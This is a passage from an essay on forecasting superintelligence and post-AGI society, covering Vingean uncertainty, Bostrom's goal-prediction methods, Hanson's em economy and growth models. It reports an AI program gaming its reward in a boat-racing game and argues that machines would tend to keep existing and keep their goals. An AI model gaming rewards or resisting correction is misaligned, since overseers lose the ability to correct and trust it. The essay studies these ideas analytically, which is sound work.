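The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page on the three schools bases the strong event-horizon claim on a comparison with chess, which is correct about moves. If you could predict every move of a stronger player, you could beat everyone that player beats by making the same moves.

But predicting the result needs no such skill. Chess organisations give players ratings, and a standard formula turns the difference between two ratings, d, into the share of the points that the stronger player can expect, with a draw counting as half a point:

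expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player can expect to score 50% of the points against an equally rated opponent. The stronger player's expected share rises to 76% with a rating gap of 200 points, 91% with 400, and 99% with 800. The formula uses only the gap in ratings and no knowledge of chess. As the gap grows, a weak player can predict the winner more reliably, even while becoming worse at guessing the strong player's moves.

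In September 1998 Yudkowsky still listed unknowability first among the features of his idea of the singularity. Ten years later, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he explained why the uncertainty is not total. Suppose the world champion Garry Kasparov is playing an amateur, and in each position you estimate the probability of each move he might make. A machine that picked moves at random with those probabilities would soon blunder and lose, yet you still expect Kasparov to win. Your uncertainty about his moves differs from your uncertainty about dice because you know that his moves, taken together, will work. Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know, where you can predict the destination without being able to predict the next turn. He later called this kind of uncertainty Vingean uncertainty.

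In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues formally for the pessimistic view that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. That contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

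Yampolskiy's argument has the same form as MacIntyre's wheel. In both, a complete prediction would already contain the invention or clever decision it predicts. Both arguments leave room for predictions that describe the invention or decision without containing it. Yampolskiy's proof also excludes very little. A spectator who had a 90% chance of guessing each move, independently, would get all 40 moves of a game right only about once in 68 games. By Yampolskiy's standard that spectator cannot predict the player, though most people would say he predicts very well. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that his result doesn't stop anyone from doing better than chance. He still considers it important for safety, since a single unforeseen decision could cause the damage.

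The chess example also makes prediction look easier than it may be, because the rules define winning and so everyone knows what Kasparov wants. If he had secretly decided to lose, or to arrange his pawns in a pattern, we could not predict the winner from his skill. Applying the example to a superintelligence therefore requires some idea of its goals.

### Three ways to guess a machine's goals

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom proposed that superintelligent machines would have the values of the people who built them, and would arrange the world to suit those values as well as possible. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people were likely to hold and get a fairly small number of possible futures. He also noted that if the future were radically unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to influence the outcome.

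Bostrom was more careful by 2012, when *The Superintelligent Will* argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. Bostrom then describes three ways people might still predict its behaviour.

If designers succeed in giving a machine a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will do so more effectively the more intelligent it is. But giving it the goal they intend is difficult. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The researchers wanted it to win races, but it found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets, and it scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the course. Someone who knew the reward could have predicted the high score, but the researchers' intentions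 alone would have suggested that the program would try to win. Even if we know a machine's true goal, we may not be able to predict what it will bring about. As Bostrom said in 1998, we might know that a machine's goal is to maximize pleasure in the universe and have no idea what physical arrangement would do that.

*Inheritance.* A machine made by copying a human brain might keep the motives of the person copied. Bostrom warns that these could change during the copying or when somebody later enhances the copy. Even a perfect copy might behave in unfamiliar ways because its circumstances would be new to any human, perhaps running a thousand times as fast alongside a thousand versions of itself. Vinge's doubt about lasting identity also applies, since it makes sense to ask what a copied person still wants only if something like a person remains. Over short periods and small changes, though,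 inheritance is probably the most informative basis for prediction, because we know far more about people than about any other kind of mind.

*Convergent instrumental goals.* Whatever a machine's final goal is, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. This kind of prediction requires no knowledge of the designers, and Bostrom thinks it works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

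The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent would tend to keep its desires as they are, make choices that leave it more choices later, and leave less to chance. He found no general tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. Real designers don't choose goals at random, so the machines that companies build could have stronger or weaker tendencies than these.

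Chess also has a convergent goal, which is to keep one's pieces. A forecast that a strong player will not give up her queen is nearly always right, but it often fails in famous games, where she sacrifices the queen because she has seen something her opponent missed. Bostrom acknowledges a similar limit on predicting machines, which might pursue convergent goals in ways that wouldn't occur to us.

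### Claims that survive both arguments

| Kind of claim | Example | Popper's argument | Vinge's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | No message will travel faster than light | allows it, unless the physics is wrong | allows it |
| Conditional claims | If AI does all the research and r is above 1, progress speeds up | allows it | allows it, up to the point where superhuman minds change the conditions |
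| Rates | Software will double in efficiency every year | allows it, but the trend may end | weakens it, since new minds would set the pace |
| Results of a contest | The more capable side will usually win | allows it | allows it if we know what both sides want |
| Common means | Most agents will try to keep their goals | allows it as a tendency | allows it as a tendency |
| Content of discoveries | What will replace today's computer chips | rules it out where it needs a new concept | rules out most of it |
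| Particular decisions | What a superintelligence will do on its first day | rules it out if the decision uses new discoveries | rules out reliable forecasts of all of them |
| Inner life | What it would be like to be a posthuman | does not apply | rules it out, or nearly |

A claim can pass both tests and still be false, or be true but too general to use. Even if a superintelligence would probably defeat people in a conflict, we would not know whether there would be a conflict. A farmer who hears that most agents want to keep their goals will not learn whether he can keep his land. More useful answers require further assumptions, for example about how many such minds there are, whether they compete and who owns them. Clemmensen's complaint about unsupported assumptions then applies fully, but people can investigate those assumptions one at a time.

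## Can the society that would follow be modelled?

To model a society that nobody has seen, a writer has to assume that something will stay the same. Some writers keep supply and demand but replace the workers with machines. Others keep natural selection, the laws of physics or the aims of whoever wins. A modeller can deduce a surprising amount from any one of these assumptions, as long as it holds.

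### Copied brains and standard economics

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed attempt so far to model such a society. Hanson assumes one new technology, emulation, in which a scan of a person's brain runs as software with that person's memories and skills. He calls such a copy an "em". A company could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. For everything else, Hanson relies on what social scientists believe about people, because ems would think and feel much as people do.

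Hanson picks one month as the em economy's doubling time. In a later post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, which means thinking at least 1,200 times as fast as we do. Biological humans would live far from the em cities, mostly retired on their investments, and for them the whole era would last a year or two.

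His main economic prediction, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, is that a competitive supply of ems would push wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs them. This is Malthus's mechanism again. It stopped working for humans once parents chose to have fewer children, but copying software doesn't depend on parents' choices and takes very little time.

A standard formula shows how it works:

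Y = K^0.4 · L^0.6

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. Competing employers pay a worker what one more worker adds to output, which is

wage = 0.6 · (K/L)^0.4

When K and L are both 1, output is 1, workers get 0.6 and the owners of capital get 0.4. Now suppose that running one em costs 0.06, including its computer, which is not counted in K. Anyone can profit from making another copy while the wage is above 0.06, so copying continues until the wage has fallen to 0.06, a tenth of what it was. This happens when L reaches 10^2.5, or about 316.

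| Case | Capital | Workers | Output | Wage | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Copying until the wage is 0.06 | 1 | 316 | 32 | 0.06 | 13 |
| The same, but capital grows tenfold | 10 | 3,160 | 316 | 0.06 | 126 |
| Capital grows 316-fold, copying stops at 316 workers | 316 | 316 | 316 | 0.6 | 126 |
| Running an em costs only 0.006 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 400 |

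The third and fourth rows have the same output, but the wage is ten times higher in the fourth. In this model, economic growth raises wages only if capital grows faster than the number of workers. Capital usually has grown faster than the number of human workers. With ems, every gain in capital makes it profitable to run more copies, which brings the wage back down to the cost of the hardware.

Whether this is good for humans depends on what they own. The average person in the original population, who had an income of 1 before the copying and still owns the same capital, now gets about 13 from capital and 0.06 from work. Somebody who owned nothing drops from 0.6 to 0.06, which covers an em's running costs but perhaps not a human's food and rent. According to Econlib, Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan broadly agree that humans as a group would consume well above subsistence, while far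 more numerous machines would earn only enough to keep going.

If somebody takes the humans' property, the average human gets 0.06 instead of 13, while total output stays at 32. The production formula is the same whether or not they keep it, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, tried to estimate this risk. In one human year, ems would live through millennia, or roughly a hundred generations. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance that none did so would be 0.995^100, or 61%. Humans would therefore have about a 40% chance of losing everything each year. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. The 0.5% is a made-up figure, and generations living under the same legal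 system are not independent trials. But the difficulty Caplan found is real, because even a constitution that lasted for a thousand years of em history, which the ems would consider a great success, would protect human property for less than one human year.

### Would the ems still be people?

Hanson infers how ems would behave from how humans behave, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan thinks employers would choose humble workaholics with almost no personal life, and then own the copies. In a 2016 Econlib post, he describes how an owner could make a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did not match those results. In June 2016, also on Econlib, he concluded that at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

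Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan reported that they were 80% wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% from the same details. He attributed half of those alleged errors to Caplan's belief that ems would be very literally like robots, with no personality and no disagreements among themselves.

On slavery, Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, and that threats of pain seem to improve only routine, physical work. He argued that employers would want copies of the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody tortures such people to get more work out of them. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built the bomb quickly. Hanson also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems would have to expect decent treatment before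 they agreed, unless they were scanned against their will.

Scott Alexander took the worry further in his review of the book. He expected companies to remove ems' desire for sex and leisure and drug them until they thought only about their task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that these traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. He added that an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist.

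Hanson's evidence comes from human minds that nobody could edit, so it is most convincing for the beginning of the em era. Once engineers could change an em slightly and compare a thousand altered copies with a thousand originals, they would find out which traits made ems more productive. One of Hanson's readers observed that an em doing the same work with 10% less computing could take over a whole industry. Some of the traits we value in people would probably survive this selection, but we can't know in advance which ones.

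### The wrong machine came first

Hanson said the book's key premise was that emulations would arrive before human-level AI built by ordinary methods, even if emulations took many centuries. Extrapolating from past progress, he had estimated that ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to match people in a typical subfield. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) had already listed the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as one of the book's least certain.

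Language models now do a good deal of paid mental work, while emulation is still far off. In 2024, researchers completed a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Emulations could still prevail if ordinary AI stalls, but they are no longer the obvious baseline. Hanson himself has become less specific. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". Ozyrus, in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, replaces the ems with fleets of agents built on language models.

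The wage result still holds after this substitution, because it requires only that someone can copy a trained worker cheaply, and people can copy AI models as easily as they could copy ems. The social details are much less secure. Hanson based his account of how ems would rest, retire and make friends on their being human. A language model needs no breaks, and no one had to consent to a fatal scan to create it. His case against docility is also weaker, since companies already train their models to be obliging.

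### Growth economics

Growth economists avoid this problem by ignoring what the machines are like inside. They ask which tasks machines can do, how fast capital accumulates, and who gets the income.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model of this kind in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, and automation gradually moves up the ranking. New capital raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, while automation lowers them by pushing workers into a shrinking set of tasks. If there is an unlimited supply of ever more complex tasks that people can do, wages can rise forever. If the ranking has a top and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces the supply of capital. The forecast therefore depends on how many very complex tasks there are that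 today's machines can't do. Nobody has data on that, and economists can't get it by studying the tasks that machines have already taken over.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the point at which machines can do everything. It revives the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income has stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can use the hammers, this no longer happens, and capital's share rises towards 100%.

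The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If nearly all income came from capital, and mostly from the kinds that poorer households don't own, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

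It would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose two people have equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of the income from capital while the other reinvests 80%. At a return of 5% a year, the thriftier person is 1.27 times as rich as the other after fifty years. At 30%, which is possible in a rapidly growing economy, that person is 3.3 times as rich. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a rival argument, in which AI gives everybody equally good investment advice and inequality stays at today's level. The two arguments use almost the same economics and differ mainly on how equal people's returns and saving rates would be.

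Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For the past 75 years, poor countries have grown faster on average because they had plenty of underused labour, which imported equipment made more productive. If labour is worth nothing, that advantage disappears.

Critics have disputed the claim that capital's share of income would reach 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, but shows that labour's share reaches zero only under one of two extreme conditions. Either people have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital grows forever relative to the number of workers. The second condition requires the return on capital to always exceed the return savers demand for waiting plus the annual rate at which machines lose value.

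Suppose that an extra dollar of machinery always adds at least 20 cents a year to output, and that savers want a return of 4 cents a year after depreciation. If machines lose 10% of their value a year, adding more is always worthwhile. If they lose 30%, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete, accumulation stops at some point and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht expects fast progress in AI to cause this sort of loss, but it may limit accumulation less than he suggests. The obsolescence lasts only as long as the progress does. While it lasts, chips lose value because the same money buys better ones next year, so the world's stock of computing can keep growing even as each chip gets cheaper.

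He also mentions land, which does limit how useful extra machines can be. But much of the income then goes to landowners, and Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs like land can make wages fall further.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raises a different objection in *AI and the Human Condition*. According to a summary on Slashdot, he argues that people will go on preferring things made by other people, and that if AI can do everything then everyone can have what they need, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. In Albrecht's terms, work that people want done by a human is a task that machines can't take over. Such work would keep labour's share above zero, though how far above depends on how much the owners of capital choose to spend on it. Thompson's point about plenty applies better to food and medicine than to things that robots can't make more of,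 such as the best stretch of coast.

All these economists assume that the law will still protect people's property and that humans will still exist. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists the continued support of human life among the assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave implicit.

### Competition and selection

Growth models usually take what people want as given. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked how competition would change those wants. He imagined minds that can copy themselves. Some devote part of their resources to play, art and friendship, but those that put everything into making more copies become the majority. Bostrom thought people may have evolved humour and music partly as displays of health and talent that were hard to fake, and that future minds might prove their quality with fewer resources. In his bleakest version, minds hand over one function after another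 to efficient specialist programs until nobody conscious is left.

How quickly this happens depends on the number of doublings. Suppose one group of minds reinvests everything and doubles every month, while another spends 5% of its income on enjoying life and so grows 5% more slowly. The first group is ahead by a factor of only 2.3 after two years, but by about 4,000 after twenty. Hanson could therefore be right that ems would stay recognisably human through a short first era, and Alexander could be right about what would happen later.

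Minds that plan ahead could partly escape this. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that a civilisation that wants happiness can spread through space almost as fast as one that only wants to spread, since it can colonise first and use the resources for happiness later. Selection then favours patience, and patient minds can have many different values. This works only if the competition eventually ends, because otherwise they would keep putting off happiness forever. Bostrom's own solution was a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that could stop the competition.

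Alexander's *Ascended Economy* applies the idea to companies. It starts with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the customer at the end of the chain is a parent who wants to drive a child to football. Automation could replace each of these people, including the customer, until companies run by software mine metal to sell to other companies that use it to mine more metal. Nobody has to plan this, as long as each replacement makes some firm more profitable.

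In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture. Governments have served ordinary people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies needed workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeated them. If AI can fill all these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests even if no machine rebels. Change in one area also makes change in the others harder to resist, since a company that no longer needs workers can lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that replacing human labour with AI will reduce society's incentive to care about humans.

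This kind of reasoning works well over long periods but poorly over short ones. It also assumes that people are looked after only while they are needed, but there are exceptions. Norway's government has drawn a large part of its income from oil for decades and still serves its citizens, though the country was a stable democracy before oil was found. Rulers in other oil states were already unaccountable and mostly stayed that way. If these cases are a guide, a lot depends on which institutions exist when human labour loses its value.

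### Physical limits

Physics constrains every society, whatever its members want. In *Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains* (1999), Sandberg used physics to work out how planet-sized computers could be built and what it would be like to be one. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy, which ends up as heat. Large minds therefore have to trade size against speed and shed the heat they produce.

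Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter, which would feel like twelve hours to a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person. For such a mind's messages to reach another speaker within a tenth of a second of its own time, that speaker must be within 30 metres. For an em at 1,200 times human speed, the limit is 25 kilometres, about the size of a city. This agrees well with Hanson's prediction that ems would crowd into dense cities, and the same reasoning would apply to any other fast minds that want to converse with little delay.

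Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month can also be checked against physics. He based it on his pattern of growth modes and on 3D printers, which can print half their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan considers the monthly doubling the craziest claim in the book. He expects zoning laws, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks to get in the way, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that one could also have used bottlenecks to rule out the earlier jumps to farming and industry.

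People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month, it would pass that total after about 13 months. Hanson has suggested that half of the growth in an em economy might come from physical expansion and half from better methods. Over a two-year era, the economy's physical size would then double 12 times, and its energy use would reach about 82,000 terawatts, nearly half of the Earth's sunlight. A third year at the same pace would need about thirty times the Earth's sunlight, so most of the power would have to come from space. It is therefore physically possible for the economy to double every month for about as long as Hanson needs. This doesn't answer Caplan's objection, because the bottlenecks he describes are mostly laws and supply chains.

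Physical limits are often too high to help much with forecasting. In 2013, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilisation that could collect all of the Sun's energy would need only about six hours' worth to send probes to every galaxy within reach. We can't predict from physics whether it would send them or stay at home.

### The winners' values

Selection shapes values only while there is competition. Bostrom's 1998 track hypothesis covers the case in which one set of values wins at the start. It suggests that a superintelligence would arrange the world to suit its makers' values. For any set of values, some arrangement of matter satisfies them best. Bostrom called this arrangement an attractor. A superintelligence with those values would have the technology to reach the attractor and no reason to turn back. The future would then be like a railway junction with a small number of tracks,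 and events would follow whichever track they took to its end.

The number of tracks is small only if few values are likely to prevail. Bostrom thought the makers' values would fail to carry over to a superintelligence only if somebody made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. But training can easily produce goals that nobody chose, as OpenAI found with its boat-racing program. The list of tracks must therefore include accidents, and nobody knows how to list those. Even without accidents, the makers might disagree, because an AI company answers to investors, staff and a government, who don't all want the same future.

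Some of Bostrom's predictions hold on nearly all the tracks. For example, he expected the winner to expand through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

In the track hypothesis, a single winner's values determine what happens, whereas in the selection models, competition among many powers determines which values survive. Bostrom did not expect several independent powers, but he said that if there were, one could predict some of their behaviour from economic rationality. To choose between the models, a forecaster first has to estimate whether one company or country could get so far ahead that nobody else mattered. People can at least measure how far apart the leading AI developers are and how long the others take to catch up.

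### Why good stories are improbable

A narrative scenario puts all of these forces into one sequence of events. The best-known recent example is AI 2027, whose milestones have so far come more slowly than it described. Writing a story can reveal conflicting assumptions that the other methods might miss, because an author who writes that a company has automated its research also has to say what the government does the next month.

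Every event the author adds also makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Readers who find every step quite believable will tend to find the story believable too, when it is in fact very likely to go wrong somewhere.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that even professionals make this mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a complete suspension of relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. But the second scenario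 can't be more likely than the first, because every case of an invasion followed by a suspension is also a case of a suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

This argument counts against a particular story, but the story's ending can still be probable if several other stories lead to it. The result is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a 95% chance, ten steps have about a 60% chance of all happening. A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and being slightly too doubtful about each.

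The same arithmetic is less damaging to *The Age of Em*, because the book is a collection of separate claims rather than a plot. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* predicts that most readers will disagree with large parts of the book, and that it will become a classic partly for that reason. If ten independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, we should expect eight to be true, even though there is only an 11% chance that all ten are. But Hanson's claims are not independent. Many assume that ems are like ordinary people, so if Caplan is right about who gets copied, many of the claims are false together.

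### Conclusions that recur

Several conclusions appear in more than one of these models, but this agreement may not confirm them if the models start from the same assumptions.

| Conclusion | Who reaches it | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for human work falls very far | Hanson; Korinek and Suh, if machines can do every task; Trammell and Patel | Machines can replace workers completely, and are cheap to multiply |
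| What humans own decides how well they live | Hanson; Trammell and Patel | Property law survives the transition |
| The economy grows much faster | Hanson; Trammell and Patel | Machines can make more machines without waiting for people |
| Competition wears away human values or influence | Bostrom in 2004; Alexander; Kulveit and colleagues | No authority stops the competition |
| Fast minds have to live close together | Hanson; Sandberg | The speed of light |

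The three models that predict the fall in wages rely on largely the same argument. In each, employers pay workers what they add to output, and copying or building machines makes human workers easy to replace. If machines remain unable to do some tasks, all three predictions could be wrong. The most useful evidence would be about how easily machines can replace workers, such as whether people still find well-paid work in occupations where AI can already do most of the tasks.

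The rows about ownership and competition conflict. Hanson's retired humans and Trammell and Patel's rich heirs are safe because the law protects them, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop protecting people who contribute nothing. Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a global and highly progressive tax on capital, has the same weakness. It would need a government strong enough to tax the owners of nearly everything for the benefit of people that government no longer depended on.

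## Is it worth thinking about that society now?

Time spent studying ems or robot heirs could be spent on problems people already have. Ethicists argued about this trade-off in the 2000s over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Its promoters promised mind-reading machines and immortality. Enough time has passed to check some of the examples from that dispute.

### From "if" to "when"

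In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007) criticized a habit he saw in both supporters and opponents of such technologies. They start with a bare possibility and end with something that people must deal with immediately, turning an "if" into a "when". For example, if doctors could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether refusing someone the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepted that, but he thought people slid from there to claiming that anyone who doubts today's research on immortality is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

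He complained mainly that people who debate a technology make it seem more credible, even when they condemn it, and that they use up ethical concern, which is scarce. Lawyers were already discussing privacy rules for thought-reading machines, while deep brain stimulation, in which switching on implanted electrodes could instantly change a patient's mood, badly needed attention. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

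Some of his examples have aged oddly. He mocked the minutes of a workshop on brain implants, which noted that paralysed patients could spell out 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and suggested that they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, a bit under half the normal speed. The forecast was too early, but it was far from absurd. (Nordmann could fairly reply that these implants pick up attempts to move the mouth and don't read thoughts.)

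Another of his improbable "ifs" was machine agency, which futurists said would force us to hold machines legally responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. As the tribunal understood it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The question had reached a tribunal within 17 years, but ordinary law was enough to answer it, and nobody seems to have needed the earlier speculation.

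Even underwater ethics has become a practical question. In 2023, the island nation of Tuvalu changed its constitution to declare that it would remain a state if the sea submerged its land. Tuvalu was responding to a measured trend, as Nordmann wanted, but it acted before the land disappeared.

### Long odds and high stakes

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that, under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people should prepare for very unlikely events if the damage would be severe enough. A rule that limits ethicists to credible scenarios would therefore make them overlook some risks worth guarding against. She added that the rule would leave scientists without ethical guidance, because they must imagine futures before they are likely in order to choose which to pursue. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and argued that people should concentrate on whatever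 is most valuable, whether or not it is current.

This answers the complaint that the imagined futures are improbable, but not the complaint about scarce attention. If the goal is to do the most good, an hour spent on thought-reading machines has to do more good than an hour spent on deep brain stimulation. Nordmann and Arie Rip made this reply in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Defenders of speculation had said that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip argued that this ignores what the same people could have done instead. They mentioned the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with each other but had attracted little interest from ethicists.

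High stakes also aren't enough to determine which improbable disaster to study, since there are endlessly many. For many of them, we can imagine the precaution causing the disaster. Suppose someone says that a treaty on AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. Unless we have some reason to think the treaty is less likely to cause extinction than to prevent it, multiplying by the stakes gives us no reason to adopt it.

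Scholars disagree about how to decide which possibilities deserve study. Brey (2012) thought that only methodologically sound forecasting could overcome the uncertainty about emerging technologies, but the record of AI forecasts suggests that this condition is hard to meet. The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position. He accepted speculation about future technology, provided that people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, but he considered it exploratory philosophy that should not be presented as applied ethics. On this view, Hanson's *The Age of Em* is legitimate speculation, but legislators should not base laws on it.

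### Steering without a map

Bostrom gave a different reason for thinking ahead in his 1998 comment on Vinge. If the aftermath of a singularity really were unknowable, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't tell what our present actions would lead to. He thought the claim of unpredictability had become a mental block. (Even Vinge allowed that speculating about the aftermath might be a matter of life and death.)

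The argument shows that anyone who tries to steer the future must believe in some foresight, but not that we have any. Someone who reasons "we ought to steer, so the future must be partly knowable" has assumed the conclusion, since whether we ought to steer depends on whether we can. Bostrom didn't make this mistake, since he had separate grounds, such as his track hypothesis, for thinking that some things are predictable.

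Steering a transition doesn't require a detailed forecast, though. Parents teach a child to read because they believe reading makes a good life more likely, even though they don't know what work the child will do at forty. Similarly, someone might think a transition is more likely to go well if many countries have a say in it than if one general controls it, without being able to describe the society that would follow in either case.

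Some people think that we should slow down because the aftermath is unknowable. If the ignorance were temporary, delay would help by giving people time to learn. But if the strict claim is right and nobody can ever learn anything about the aftermath, waiting won't reduce the ignorance. Someone who still prefers to wait must then believe that the present is better than what will probably come next. That belief is already a forecast, and Cowen's advice to take the plunge also depended on one.

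### What can wait for better machines

Even if people have some foresight, they might do better to wait. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could presumably solve these problems faster than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) tries to separate the problems that can be left to such a machine from those that can't. It accepts that some work should wait. For instance, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, paying chemists to search for drug candidates by hand today has limited value.

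His case for acting now starts from the idea that AI could produce a century of technical progress in a decade. To illustrate this, he compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 tenfold. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

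People would not speed up with the technology, so MacAskill compares the result to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but officials would still have to read the advice, decide whether to trust it, and get it through institutions with fixed schedules. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

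Some problems would also arise before the machines that could solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because that group would control it.

Other choices are made early and then persist. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill expects major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last major space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years, effectively unchanged. Treaties take years to negotiate, and presidents and chief executives serve for years, so the treaties and leaders in place at the start of a fast transition may still be in place at the end.

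His most interesting argument is about bargains that people will accept only while they don't know who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner will control all the world's resources. Suppose also that the value of a share grows with its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. Racing is then worth 0.5 to each country, while a promise to split everything equally is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, so both should prefer the promise.

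Now suppose one country pulls ahead and has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.8 to it, so it will refuse an equal split and hold out for at least 64% (since √0.64 = 0.8). At 95% it will want at least 90%, and once it has won, it will want everything. In this model, the weaker side's best possible deal gets worse and then vanishes, which is a good reason to negotiate early. But the winner will no longer need to keep its promise, so an early treaty is worth little unless something still binds the winner afterwards, such as inspectors who can check what its machines are doing.

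The argument for early action also depends on lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time once it is reached. Tyrannies have usually ended because rulers died, their heirs quarrelled, or soldiers refused to shoot. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove all these weaknesses. Software can preserve a set of goals exactly, check its copies against one another for errors, and replace police who might refuse orders.

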